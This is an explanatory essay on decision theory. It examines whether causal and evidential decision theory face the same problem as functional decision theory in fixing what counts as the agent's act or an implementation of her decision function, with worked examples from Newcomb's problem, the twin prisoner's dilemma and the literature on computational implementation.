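# Do causal and evidential decision theory share functional decision theory's problem of identifying the act?

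## Background: three decision theories and what it takes to implement a function

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. Most philosophers who work on it favour one of two theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by their expected effects. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks them by how strongly each would indicate a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a third, functional decision theory (FDT), in two 2017 papers, building on earlier work by Yudkowsky and Wei Dai. An agent who follows FDT thinks of herself as computing a mathematical function, called her decision function, that maps situations to choices. She asks which output of that function would lead to the best result, and acts accordingly.

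FDT therefore needs facts about which physical processes (brains, predictors, machines) compute the agent's function. Critics doubt that such facts exist, or think there are far too many of them. Defenders reply that CDT and EDT must also say which physical events are the agent's act and what accompanies it, so the difficulty counts against all three theories or none. Judging that reply requires some formal decision theory and a little philosophy of computation.

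### The three formulas

All three theories have the agent choose the option with the highest expected utility, where an option is one of the things she chooses between, as the theory represents it. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, write the theories in matching notation. Let a stand for an option and s for a state of the world, meaning a way things might be in the respects that bear on the choice. An option and a state together determine an outcome, o[a, s], and u(o[a, s]) is a number for how good the agent judges that outcome to be. P is her credence function, which assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1 according to how confident she is of it. The sign Σₛ is an instruction to add up what follows it over all the states. The expected utility U(a) of an option is then:

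EDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) · u(o[a, s])

CDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(Act = a)) · u(o[a, s])

FDT: U(a) = Σₛ P(s | do(fdt(P, G) = a)) · u(o[a, s])

The utilities and the summation are the same in every line. Only the probability of the state changes, and with it what the agent lets vary when she compares options. What she lets vary is the theory's notion of dependence.

In the first formula, P(s | a) is ordinary conditional probability, her credence in s on the assumption that she in fact does a. It equals P(s and a) divided by P(a), so it is undefined for any option she is certain she will not take. The probability of any state that correlates with the act, for whatever reason, can differ from one option to another.

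The do operator in the second formula comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The agent has a graph G in which arrows run from causes to effects, and one node, Act, stands for what she does. To evaluate do(Act = a), she sets that node to a, recalculates everything downstream of it, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. A correlation between her act and something upstream, such as her character or a prediction already made, therefore does not affect the result. Other causal decision theorists use no graph and instead use her credence in the counterfactual "if I were to do a, s would obtain". Soares and Levinstein treat the two versions as interchangeable for their purposes.

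FDT uses the same operator but applies it to a different node. The graph shows logical as well as causal influence, and it contains a node, fdt(P, G), for the output of the agent's decision function when the inputs are her credences and her graph. She sets that node to a, which changes her own act and anything else whose behaviour depends on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that FDT also differs from CDT in how it treats observations. A CDT agent updates her credences on what she sees, while an FDT agent changes the input of the function on which she intervenes. This difference doesn't matter when the agent observes nothing relevant before she chooses, as in the two standard problems below.

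The formulas all take a list of options as given. Philosophers use "act" to mean something an agent does, such as raising her arm, rather than something that merely happens to her or in her, such as a spasm that makes her arm go up. On a common view, the difference is that an act is intentional, at least under some description. Yudkowsky and Soares take the Act node in CDT to represent a physical fact about how the agent's body behaves, and the node in FDT to represent a logical fact about how her decision function behaves.

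### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Robert Nozick introduced philosophers to Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. The predictor has now left. The agent can take the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). For simplicity, each dollar counts as one unit of utility.

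EDT favours one-boxing because it is much better news than two-boxing. If the agent takes only the opaque box, her credence that it is full is 0.99, and the expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. If she takes both, her credence that it is full is 0.01, and the expected utility is 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

CDT recommends taking both boxes. The prediction has already been made, so the probability that the opaque box is full is some number p whichever option the agent takes. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is 1,000 more for every value of p.

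FDT recommends the same act as EDT and, in this case, assigns the same expected values, but its reasoning resembles CDT's. The predictor bases its forecast on an accurate model of how the agent decides. When the agent supposes that her decision function outputs "one box", she also supposes that the model gave the same result and that the box is very probably full, so the expected value is 990,000. When she supposes that it outputs "two boxes", the expected value is 11,000.

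In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent and a twin who reasons exactly as she does sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. An agent who follows CDT holds q fixed because her choice cannot causally affect her twin's. Cooperating is then worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1, which is always more, so she defects. An agent who follows EDT treats her own choice as conclusive evidence that her twin chooses the same, so she compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates, reasoning that a single function determines both choices, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each.

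Evidential decision theory can recommend cooperating even if the twin is imperfect. Suppose that the two match with probability r, whichever option the agent takes. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3r and defecting 5(1 − r) + r, so the theory recommends cooperating when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Its recommendation can therefore depend on a judgement about how alike two people are.

EDT and FDT give the same advice in both of these problems, so Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion to separate them. In this hypothetical case, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, cancer. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. Under the simplest version of EDT, she abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT,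 she smokes because her choice has no effect on whether she has it. Under FDT, she also smokes, because the lesion does not model her reasoning and so she holds it fixed when she supposes a different output of her decision function. FDT therefore needs a principled way to distinguish things that change with that output, like the predictor, from things that don't, like the lesion.

### Subjunctive dependence

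Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between a predictor and the agent it predicts subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function. The standard example is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. They may differ in design and never exchange a signal, but anyone who reads 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows the same. The relation doesn't hold between the colours of two calculators that both happen to be pink, because if the owner of one had bought a green calculator instead, the other would still be pink.

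In functional decision theory (FDT), causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris who copies a calculator's display depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the display had shown one. FDT also includes dependence between systems when no causal path runs from one to the other.

The definition requires an agent to suppose that her function gave a different output. This is impossible, because mathematics fixes a given function's output on a given input, and neither founding paper offers a full theory of how to reason from such suppositions. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that the impossibility disappears if "the agent's decision function" means whichever function she turns out to compute, because she might have computed a different one.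 This reading helps with the logical problem but doesn't explain what makes it true that she computes one function rather than another.

The founding papers are also imprecise about how close a match must be. Soares and Levinstein describe a good predictor as someone who uses the same or a similar decision procedure, and they concede that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms, which nobody has yet supplied. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor contains an accurate representation of the agent's function rather than literally implementing it, and they treat that representation as a twin inside the predictor's mind. So it is unclear what counts as an instance of the agent (a run, copy or simulation of her), even before anyone asks what computing a function amounts to. On that question, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations.

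### Implementation as a mapping

Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as a calculator, and the abstract function it computes. The simplest account goes back to papers Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* states it in two conditions. First, there must be a mapping, a rule that assigns computational states to the system's physical states. Second, whenever the computation goes from state s1 to state s2, a system in a physical state that maps to s1 must go on to one that maps to s2. Every claim that a system implements a computation therefore depends on some mapping.

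An electrical logic gate described in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021) shows how much depends on the choice of mapping. The gate has two inputs and one output, and each carries either a low voltage (1 to 3 volts) or a high one (4 to 6 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. The first three columns of the table give the gate's physical behaviour, and the other two give that behaviour under two mappings.

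| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Low = False, high = True | Low = True, high = False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | False, False → False | True, True → True |
| low | high | low | False, True → False | True, False → True |
| high | low | low | True, False → False | False, True → True |
| high | high | high | True, True → True | False, False → False |

The fourth column is the truth table for AND, and the fifth is the truth table for OR. Both correctly describe the same gate, and its voltages give no reason to prefer either description. William MacAskill's objection to FDT relies on the same sort of ambiguity in a pair of calculators.

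The second mapping only swaps two labels, but mappings can also differ in how they group physical states. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a gate that emits more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. Suppose voltages above a threshold count as 1 and those below it count as 0. The gate then computes AND if the threshold is 5 volts and OR if it is 2.5 volts. If the inputs are 3 volts and 1 volt, the output might be 3 volts, which counts as 0 with the first threshold and 1 with the second.

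### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

One gate can implement two functions, and Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that the number is unlimited if any mapping is allowed. His claim concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a fixed set of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. In the basic version of the claim, these automata have no inputs or outputs.

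Shagrir illustrates the proof with a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, running through the sequence ABABABA. We label the rock's total physical conditions at one-minute intervals from 12:00 to 12:06 as S0 to S6. Putnam assumes that a system of this kind never returns to exactly the same total condition, so all seven are different. We can then define a physical state a as "S0 or S2 or S4 or S6" and a physical state b as "S1 or S3 or S5", and map a to A and b to B. Under this mapping the rock implements the automaton, because it alternates between a and b just when the automaton alternates between A and B. The same behavior of the rock also implements an automaton that cycles through ABCABCA if we instead map "S0 or S3 or S6" to A, "S1 or S4" to B, and "S2 or S5" to C.

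Putnam's argument needs the assumption about repetition, because a condition that occurred at both 12:00 and 12:01 would have to map to both A and B. David Chalmers rejects the argument but grants the assumption for the sake of discussion in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, because a result limited to systems that never repeat themselves would still be strong. He objects that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions in other circumstances.

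Putnam's conclusion is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. Once we fix which physical events are the inputs and outputs, a rock with the wrong ones no longer implements the automaton. But a system with the right ones still implements, by the same method, all of the infinitely many automata that would connect those inputs to those outputs. How much this weaker result affects FDT depends on what a decision function is. Kocurek models the agent's algorithm as a plain function and sets aside the finer notion on which two different algorithms can share all their inputs and outputs. On the plain reading, which function an agent implements depends on how its inputs and outputs are labelled, not on its intermediate steps, and Fresco's gate leaves that labelling open.

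John Searle reached a similar conclusion less formally in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He inferred that implementation is relative to an observer and not an intrinsic feature of the physical world. *Searle's Wall* (2013) objects that the same reasoning, applied to motion and to meaning, would have consequences that nobody accepts.

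Implementation triviality is the thesis that almost any physical process implements almost any computation if mappings are unrestricted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes unlimited pancomputationalism, on which every sufficiently complex system performs every computation, or at least a vast number of unrelated ones, from the more modest limited version. The limited version holds that every system performs some computations, perhaps only a few, and that its objective properties determine which. The evidence for the limited version is much stronger. Putnam's proof of the unlimited version relies on groupings constructed after the fact to fit a chosen computation, and many philosophers deny that these count as implementations. Shagrir's gate, which supports the limited version, needs only a uniform threshold of the kind ordinarily used in engineering, and its behaviour holds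 for all possible inputs. Shagrir reports that Chalmers accepts that many physical systems implement more than one automaton.

The two theses have different consequences for the twin prisoner's dilemma. If every complex system computes every function, then the twin computes the agent's decision function, but so do the walls of both rooms, so computing it doesn't distinguish the twin from the walls. If each system computes several functions, the walls may well not compute the agent's decision function. But we still don't know which of the functions that the agent's brain computes is her decision function, or whether the twin counts as computing it.

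## Stating the objection and the counter-charge so that they can be tested

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) turned this uncertainty into an objection. He argues that no fact settles which physical processes run the agent's algorithm, and so no fact settles what she should do under FDT. He published the critique on the online forum LessWrong, where several FDT supporters replied. One of them, Abram Demski, suggested that other decision theories have the same problem, and the counter-charge develops his suggestion.

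### The two calculators

Under FDT, an agent should treat the predictor's forecast as varying with her choice but the lesion as fixed, because the predictor runs her algorithm and the lesion doesn't. So if it is indeterminate which processes run the same algorithm, it is also indeterminate which correlations she should consider.

To show that it is indeterminate whether two machines run the same algorithm, MacAskill compares two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign land and is identical, except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't and omits it when the ordinary one shows it. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5. For 2 − 6, they show −4 and 4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning in that country, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms.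 But if people there write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

MacAskill concludes that there are just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret what they display. More generally, he thinks a physical process implements one algorithm rather than another only relative to an interpretation of its inputs and outputs. A predictor's simulation of the agent is a physical process too, so whether it runs her algorithm depends on the interpretation we choose, and he regards that choice as arbitrary. In Newcomb's problem, FDT then recommends one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another. MacAskill expects the same problem for any account of when two algorithms are similar, or of when one algorithm's output depends on another's.

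The calculator example supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It shows that someone who knew only the physical behaviour of the two machines couldn't tell whether they compute the same function, which is also the lesson of Fresco's logic gate. But a visitor to the foreign land could find out what the minus sign means by watching shopkeepers use it, so facts about use might determine which function a machine computes even if its physical workings don't. The example leaves open whether a simulation or a twin has anything comparable to the shopkeepers' use. The predictor does at least use her simulation in a particular way, since she reads its output and fills the box accordingly.

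MacAskill says that the best reply Yudkowsky and Soares could make would be a compelling philosophical account of when a physical process performs a computation. But he objects that almost all existing accounts rely on mappings and so imply that very many processes run very many algorithms at once. In his example, the physical process underlying some part of the US economy happens to be isomorphic to the agent's algorithm, which means that its states correspond to the algorithm's states and follow one another in the same pattern. When the agent supposes that her algorithm gave a different output, she must then suppose that the economy went differently as well. That would probably change how good the outcome is, although the economy has nothing to do with her choice.

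### Strict sameness or any recoding

The calculators and the economy together create a dilemma for FDT, which is easiest to see in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the agent and her twin each have a nerve that carries either a high or a low voltage to the hand. A high voltage makes the hand press a round button, and a low voltage makes it press a square one. The organisers pay according to which buttons are pressed, counting round as cooperation and square as defection, with the same payoffs as before. The two brains are physically alike, so their voltages always match.

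Under the obvious mapping, a high voltage means "cooperate" in both brains. Both then compute the same function, and the agent compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. We could instead keep that mapping for the agent but reverse it for the twin, so that his high voltage means "defect" and his low voltage means "cooperate". His nerve, his hand and the buttons would be unchanged, but he would then compute a function that gives "defect" whenever hers gives "cooperate".

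If we read "the same mathematical function" strictly in Soares and Levinstein's definition of subjunctive dependence, the twin does not implement the agent's function under the new mapping. She therefore holds fixed the probability q that he presses the round button. Because we read a voltage differently, FDT's verdict has changed to defection, which is also CDT's verdict.

Supporters of FDT could avoid this by allowing for recoding. On this more generous rule, a process depends on the agent's function if we can translate its outputs into hers by swapping labels. When she supposes that her function gives "cooperate", she supposes that the twin's gives "defect". Under the new mapping that is a high voltage, so he presses the round button and she gets 3. When she supposes that her function gives "defect", his voltage is low and she gets 1. Working out the payoffs from the twin's label instead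 of his button would wrongly give her 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting.

| Rule for sameness | Reading of the twin's high voltage | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | FDT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | "cooperate" | 3 | 1 | cooperate |
| Strict | "defect" | 3q | 4q + 1 | defect |
| Any recoding | "cooperate" | 3 | 1 | cooperate |
| Any recoding | "defect" | 3 | 1 | cooperate |

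Under the generous rule, the labels on the twin's voltages no longer matter, but the agent's choice can depend on an economic process that matches her decision function only by coincidence. Suppose that she values economic growth at 10 and stagnation at 0, and that some economic process matches her decision function, with growth in the place of "defect" and stagnation in the place of "cooperate". Defecting is then worth 1 + 10 = 11 and cooperating is worth 3, so she defects to get growth that she cannot cause. If growth is in the place of "cooperate" instead, cooperating is worth 13 and defecting is worth 1, so she cooperates.

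How bad this is depends on what "any recoding" covers. A decision function gives an output for a vast range of situations, and it would be a remarkable accident if part of the economy would have responded to all of them in the same pattern. But if a mapping only has to fit what the process actually did, as in Putnam's argument about the rock, almost any process has one. Such a mapping also leaves open which physical condition corresponds to the output the agent doesn't choose, so we could assign either growth or stagnation to that output and get whichever verdict we liked.

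The dilemma isn't exhaustive, though. There may be intermediate rules that count the twin as an instance under either reading of his voltages but exclude the economy. To adopt one, supporters of FDT need a reason other than that it gives the verdicts they want.

### Isomorphic algorithms

A commenter on MacAskill's post agreed that FDT is indeterminate but rejected the example. The commenter wrote that the two calculators are clearly isomorphic, just as they would be if they used different numbering systems, and that this is enough, without asking whether their algorithms are really the same. Likewise, if a simulation of the agent answers in French, she should compare the outcome if she says "one-box" and it says "une boîte" with the outcome if she says "two-box" and it says "deux boîtes". The outcome is better if both one-box.

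This amounts to accepting the generous rule, which stops the verdict from changing when we relabel the twin's voltages or translate the simulation's answers. The rule doesn't help with the economy, because MacAskill stipulates that the economic process is isomorphic too.

The commenter also proposed a principle for choosing interpretations: use those that are relevant to the problem. An agent and her simulation differ in weight, speed, power consumption and when they run, but these differences don't matter in Newcomb's problem because the contents of the box don't depend on them. The principle is a sensible way to decide which features of a process to map, but it doesn't determine which processes to include, because the economy is relevant to the payoffs of anyone who cares about growth. To do that, it would have to require a particular kind of relevance, such as a role in producing the prediction,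 and that requirement goes beyond isomorphism.

Another response is to build the dependence into the problem. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) assumes that subjunctive dependence between agent and predictor is part of Newcomb's problem and infers that one-boxing must be correct. A decision problem can stipulate facts. But if MacAskill is right, stipulating that two calculators compute the same function only settles how we interpret their displays, and it is odd for a choice of interpretation to determine what someone ought to do.

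### The counter-charge

The counter-charge comes from two replies that Demski made to different parts of MacAskill's critique. One answers the complaint that FDT is only a promissory note, because its founders never explained how to evaluate the counterfactuals it uses. Demski cited *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), which presented a predecessor of FDT. As Demski reports it, Yudkowsky observed that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how anyone learns it. In Demski's view, the two theories are equally promissory in this respect. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* makes a similar complaint, that causal decision theorists had taken the distribution of counterfactual outcomes for granted.

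Demski also replied to the charge of indeterminacy itself, writing that the problems behind it seem to affect other decision theories too, and that FDT is at least an attempt to address them. For CDT, he appealed to the idea that physics is mathematics, an argument he later withdrew. For EDT, he had in mind agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. He added that he needs facts about which algorithms are running anyway, to deal with anthropic uncertainty (uncertainty about which of several observers one is). Another commenter suggested that nobody could reason abstractly about anything without being able to identify algorithms in physical processes, but admitted having no justification for this.

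Demski also conceded that the indeterminacy is a big challenge for FDT, and agreed that a successful account of computation should not imply that very many processes run very many algorithms. He pointed out that Bayesians already regard the probabilities in a decision problem as deeply indeterminate, which makes a further indeterminacy seem less bad, but he added that "greater indeterminacy is still worse".

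These remarks suggest an argument but don't spell it out. It can be reconstructed with five premises:

1. To reach a verdict, FDT needs an answer to the question of which physical processes implement the agent's decision function.
2. The physical facts don't settle that answer, and different answers lead to different verdicts.
3. To reach a verdict, CDT and EDT need an answer to the question of which physical events are the agent's act, how finely to describe it, and what changes with it.
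4. The physical facts don't settle that answer either, and different answers lead to different verdicts.
5. If an indeterminacy is a reason to reject one decision theory, it is an equal reason to reject any other theory that has the same indeterminacy.

It follows that the indeterminacy counts against all three theories or against none.

The first two premises are MacAskill's, and anyone making the counter-charge grants them. The third is hard to deny. The formulas for CDT and EDT apply to a list of options that someone has already drawn up, and also require a causal graph or a set of conditional probabilities.

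Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. It makes separate claims about CDT and EDT, and either could be true without the other. If only CDT's verdicts vary, for instance, the conclusion is merely that FDT is no worse off than CDT.

Yudkowsky's point about causal structure does little to support the fourth premise, because it concerns what an agent can know. An agent who doesn't know the causal structure of her situation can assign probabilities to several candidates and average over them. She can do the same in FDT if she is merely ignorant. Let c be her credence that the predictor's simulation implements her function. One-boxing is better by 979,000 (990,000 against 11,000) if it does and worse by 1,000 if it doesn't, so the expected advantage of one-boxing is:

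979,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 980,000c − 1,000

This is positive whenever c is above 1/980, or about 0.1%, so an agent who thought it even slightly likely that the simulation implements her function would one-box. MacAskill's objection would then make little practical difference to Newcomb's problem. But he claims that there is no fact about whether the simulation implements her function, and if he is right, it is unclear what c could be a credence in. To match his objection, the counter-charge has to show that there is sometimes no fact about what the act is or what depends on it, not merely that such facts are hard to discover.

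### Same kind, same amount or same effect

The phrase "the same indeterminacy" in the fifth premise could mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that the theories have the same kind of indeterminacy, in that each requires a choice that the physical facts don't determine. This is very probably true but proves little, because almost any theory that uses ordinary words has some vague ones. For example, nobody can say to the millisecond when a hand starts to move towards a box, so many slightly different events could count as taking it.

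A stronger claim is that the theories are equally indeterminate. This would matter because, as Demski remarks, more indeterminacy is worse. But it isn't clear how to measure indeterminacy. Counting candidates doesn't help, since there are infinitely many moments at which the hand's movement could be said to begin and infinitely many mappings from voltages to outputs.

FDT also seems to have much of CDT's indeterminacy as well as its own. MacAskill notes that it works like CDT except for the additional correlations it includes. If there is no fact about what an act causes, both theories have a problem, but only FDT also needs facts about implementation. But FDT may avoid some of the difficulty of locating the act. An agent who supposes a different output of her decision function also supposes a different decision, motor command and movement, so she may not have to choose which of these is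 the act.

Demski questions whether the extra structure FDT needs is harder to learn than causal structure. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. The robot might find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on different computers and are causally independent. This doubt about which inference is easier is reasonable, but it leaves open whether any fact makes the robot's inference correct.

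The strongest claim is that the indeterminacy changes what the theories tell an agent to do in a comparable range of cases. The amount of indeterminacy doesn't determine its effect on verdicts. In Newcomb's problem, the hand's movement could begin at any of infinitely many moments, but CDT recommends two-boxing whichever we choose, because the predictor left long before all of them. By contrast, if sameness is strict, two readings of the twin's voltages are enough to reverse FDT's verdict.

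A decision theory is supposed to recommend options, so we should care most about how the indeterminacy affects its verdicts. The fifth premise is convincing only if "the same indeterminacy" means the same effect on verdicts. If the counter-charge shows only that the theories share the same kind of indeterminacy, critics can accept it and still say that FDT is much worse off.

### What a tu quoque can prove

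The counter-charge is a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), a reply that turns an accusation back on the accuser. Such replies are often fallacious. A son does not refute his mother's warning that smoking is dangerous by pointing out that she smokes. But the counter-charge is about the theories, not their supporters' conduct, so it can legitimately challenge the standard behind the accusation. MacAskill's standard is roughly that a decision theory has a serious problem if its verdicts depend on an arbitrary choice. If CDT's verdicts also depend on one, anyone who accepts the standard must count this against CDT, give up the standard, or find a relevant difference between the cases.

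The counter-charge matters to MacAskill because his recommended alternative to FDT is a version of CDT called global causal decision theory. He uses it to evaluate characters and dispositions as well as acts. The counter-charge would not trouble a critic who was willing to reject CDT, EDT and FDT.

Even a successful tu quoque shows only that CDT and EDT share FDT's problem. Someone more confident in CDT or EDT than in MacAskill's standard should then give up the standard, and with it this objection to FDT, while someone more confident in the standard should reject all three theories. The shared problem doesn't favour either response, and it doesn't make FDT determinate. If sameness is strict, a new reading of the twin's voltages still turns cooperation into defection, whatever difficulties CDT has. Other objections to FDT also remain, such as MacAskill's complaint that it sometimes recommends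 an option that the agent knows for certain to be worse.

Another exchange about MacAskill's critique shows how easily a tu quoque can prove less than it seems to. He imagines a physical process, similar to the lesion, that influences both whether people one-box and whether the opaque box is full. We then alter the process little by little until it resembles a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Several commenters replied that every theory that tells agents to choose the best option has sudden switches. One gave the example of a traveller whose preference between two hotels switches at some point as the price of one changes by imperceptible steps.

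The hotel example shows that sudden switches are not a defect in themselves. However, the two hotels are almost equally good at the point where the traveller switches, so she would lose almost nothing by choosing wrongly there. Newcomb's problem is different if a process must either implement the agent's function or not. At the switching point, two-boxing goes from 1,000 better than one-boxing to 979,000 worse.

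Demski's example is closer to what the reply needs. A coin toss determines which of two causal structures holds, and a small adjustment to the coin can reverse CDT's verdict. If the adjustment changes how the coin lands, the values of the options jump in CDT as well. But there is a plain fact about how the coin landed, and MacAskill denies that there is always such a fact about whether a process has become a simulation of the agent.

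### Grain, location and dependence

Premise 3 is that CDT and EDT must identify the act. This involves three separate questions, and the theories may do well on one and badly on another.

One question is how finely to describe an option (its grain). Suppose an agent can walk to work, which is worth 7 to her, or take the bus. The 8:05 bus is worth 10 and the slower 8:20 bus is worth 2. If "take the bus" is a single option and she thinks she would be equally likely to take either bus, its expected value is 6 and she should walk. If the two buses are separate options, she should take the 8:05. The coarser list seems to be a mistake because it leaves out a choice she has. A change of grain is a problem for a theory only when neither list is better than the other.

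A second question, about location, is which physical events make up the act. When the agent takes a box, she makes a decision in her brain, her brain sends a motor command, and then her hand moves. Any of these might be the act, and some people would include every run of the same program, wherever it takes place. The answer can affect what counts as a consequence. Something the motor command causes before the hand moves is an effect of the act if the act is the command, but not if the act is the movement.

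The remaining question is what changes with the act, which may be uncertain even when we know which event is the act. Each theory understands this dependence differently.

### The relabelling and relocation tests

Two tests can show whether an indeterminacy affects a theory's verdicts. In the relabelling test, we change the mapping between physical and computational states, keep every physical event the same, and see whether the verdict changes. The new reading of the twin's voltages is an example. FDT fails this test if we define sameness strictly and passes if we allow any recoding. In the relocation test, we identify the act with a different physical event that could equally be called the act, and see whether the verdict changes.

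The counter-charge needs the relocation test because the formulas for CDT and EDT don't include mappings. Relabelling the twin's voltages can affect those theories only if the agent describes her options, or the states of the world, in computational terms. But both theories must specify where the act is located, so they might pass the relabelling test and still have a comparable weakness.

Both tests must keep the payoffs attached to the same physical events and leave the agent's credences about those events unchanged. Otherwise the verdict might differ because we changed the problem. A verdict changes only if the theory recommends different behaviour. If the theory recommends pressing the round button, and we rename that button "defect", then recommending "defect" is the same advice. A change in the expected values doesn't change the verdict either if the ranking of the options stays the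 same.

The tests must be equally strict for all the theories. Critics of FDT can easily make it fail the relabelling test if they may use any mapping, including one constructed after the fact to fit a rock. FDT's defenders could make CDT fail just as easily if they may identify the act with an event that nobody would ordinarily call something the agent does, such as a heartbeat. We would learn little from either result. If CDT's supporters may insist on a reasonable candidate for the act, FDT's supporters may insist on a reasonable mapping, and each side must say what makes a candidate reasonable without appealing to the verdict it produces.

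## Locating the act in causal decision theory

The counter-charge works against CDT only if two physical events are sometimes equally good candidates for the agent's act and CDT's recommendation depends on which one we pick. A causal decision theorist has to pick before she calculates anything, because the do operator in the CDT formula sets a node called Act, and the name doesn't determine which event the node stands for.

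The theorist also needs a list of options, because the formula can be applied to any proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is very high, but nobody ought to bring it about now, because nobody can. The rules of roulette determine which bets are available, but outside such games the theorist must draw up the list herself. "The agent decides to take one box" and "the agent's hand closes on one box" describe different events, so the theorist's choice of which to list also determines where the act is located.

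### What an agent can do at will

David Lewis's influential account in "Causal Decision Theory" (1981) treats an agent's options as propositions that she can make true at will, exactly one of which will be true. The options are as specific as her control allows, so how specific they are depends on her abilities and not on the theorist's preferences. If she can choose which hand to raise, "I raise a hand" is not an option, because she can also make the more specific "I raise my left hand" true at will.

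The difficulty is in the words "at will". Schwarz, in the blog post *What are our options?*, supposes that he can raise his hand at will. By raising it, he also makes true the conjunction "I raise my hand and Julius Caesar crossed the Rubicon". This is more specific than "I raise my hand", so Lewis's definition seems to replace the ordinary option with one that mentions Caesar. Lewis could say that nobody makes the conjunction true at will, but he never explained what "at will" means, as Schwarz (2020) notes in *Objects of Choice*.

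Hedden raises a different problem. Jane, a hiker, comes to a fast-flowing creek that she can ford, though she seriously doubts it. Getting across would be better than turning back or looking for an easier crossing upstream. If "I ford the creek" is an option, its expected utility is calculated on the supposition that she gets across. The possibility that she tries and is swept away has a probability of zero on that supposition, so it doesn't count against fording, even though it is what worries her. Hedden takes the case to refute Lewis and Richard Jeffrey, who developed the best-known version of EDT. Schwarz replies that neither held the definition of an option that Hedden refutes. Lewis required that the agent can act at will, and it is doubtful that Jane can ford a creek at will when her success depends so much on the water.

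### Decisions as options

Hedden's own view is that an agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. He argues for it from three requirements: she must be able to do whatever is an option for her, she must believe she is able to do it, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He supports the last requirement with a variation on the creek case, in which Twin Jane has exactly Jane's beliefs and desires but couldn't get across. Hedden finds it implausible that the two women ought to do different things, since neither is in a position to know whether she can cross. Decisions seem to meet all three requirements. On a view Hedden takes from Michael Bratman, an agent can decide to do anything unless she believes she would fail to do it if she so decided, so the decisions she can make depend only on her beliefs.

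Treating the decision, rather than the behaviour, as the act can reverse causal decision theory's verdict. In one of Hedden's examples, someone would like to skip church tomorrow but believes that God punishes people who decide to stay away, but not those who forget or oversleep. Suppose that a morning at home is worth 5, church 0 and God's anger −100. Suppose also that she thinks that if she stays at home, there is a 3% chance it will be because she decided to. Staying at home is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, which is better than going to church. Deciding to stay at home is worth 5 − 100 = −95, which is much worse than deciding to go.

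Hedden concludes that the decision is the right thing to evaluate, because it is a mistake to recommend an action that looks good only if the agent doesn't decide on it. Schwarz describes a similar case, in which an agent gets a reward for closing her eyes unintentionally and a punishment for doing so intentionally. If "I close my eyes" were an option, both CDT and EDT could wrongly favour it. This is a good reason to prefer the decision, because advice is meant to be acted on, and someone who asks what to do about church tomorrow can act on the answer only by making up her mind.

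Treating options as decisions also settles a dispute about how to divide up a course of action. Suppose a professor is invited to contribute to a volume. Accepting and writing the article is worth 10, say, declining is worth 0, and accepting without writing is worth −10. She could write the article if she accepted, but she is 90% sure that she would procrastinate and not write it. If her options are "accept" and "decline", accepting is worth 1 − 9 = −8, so she should decline. If "accept and write" is also an option, she should choose it. Hedden replies that she can't write the article now and can only decide what to do. Any decision to accept will probably leave the article unwritten, so she should decide to decline.

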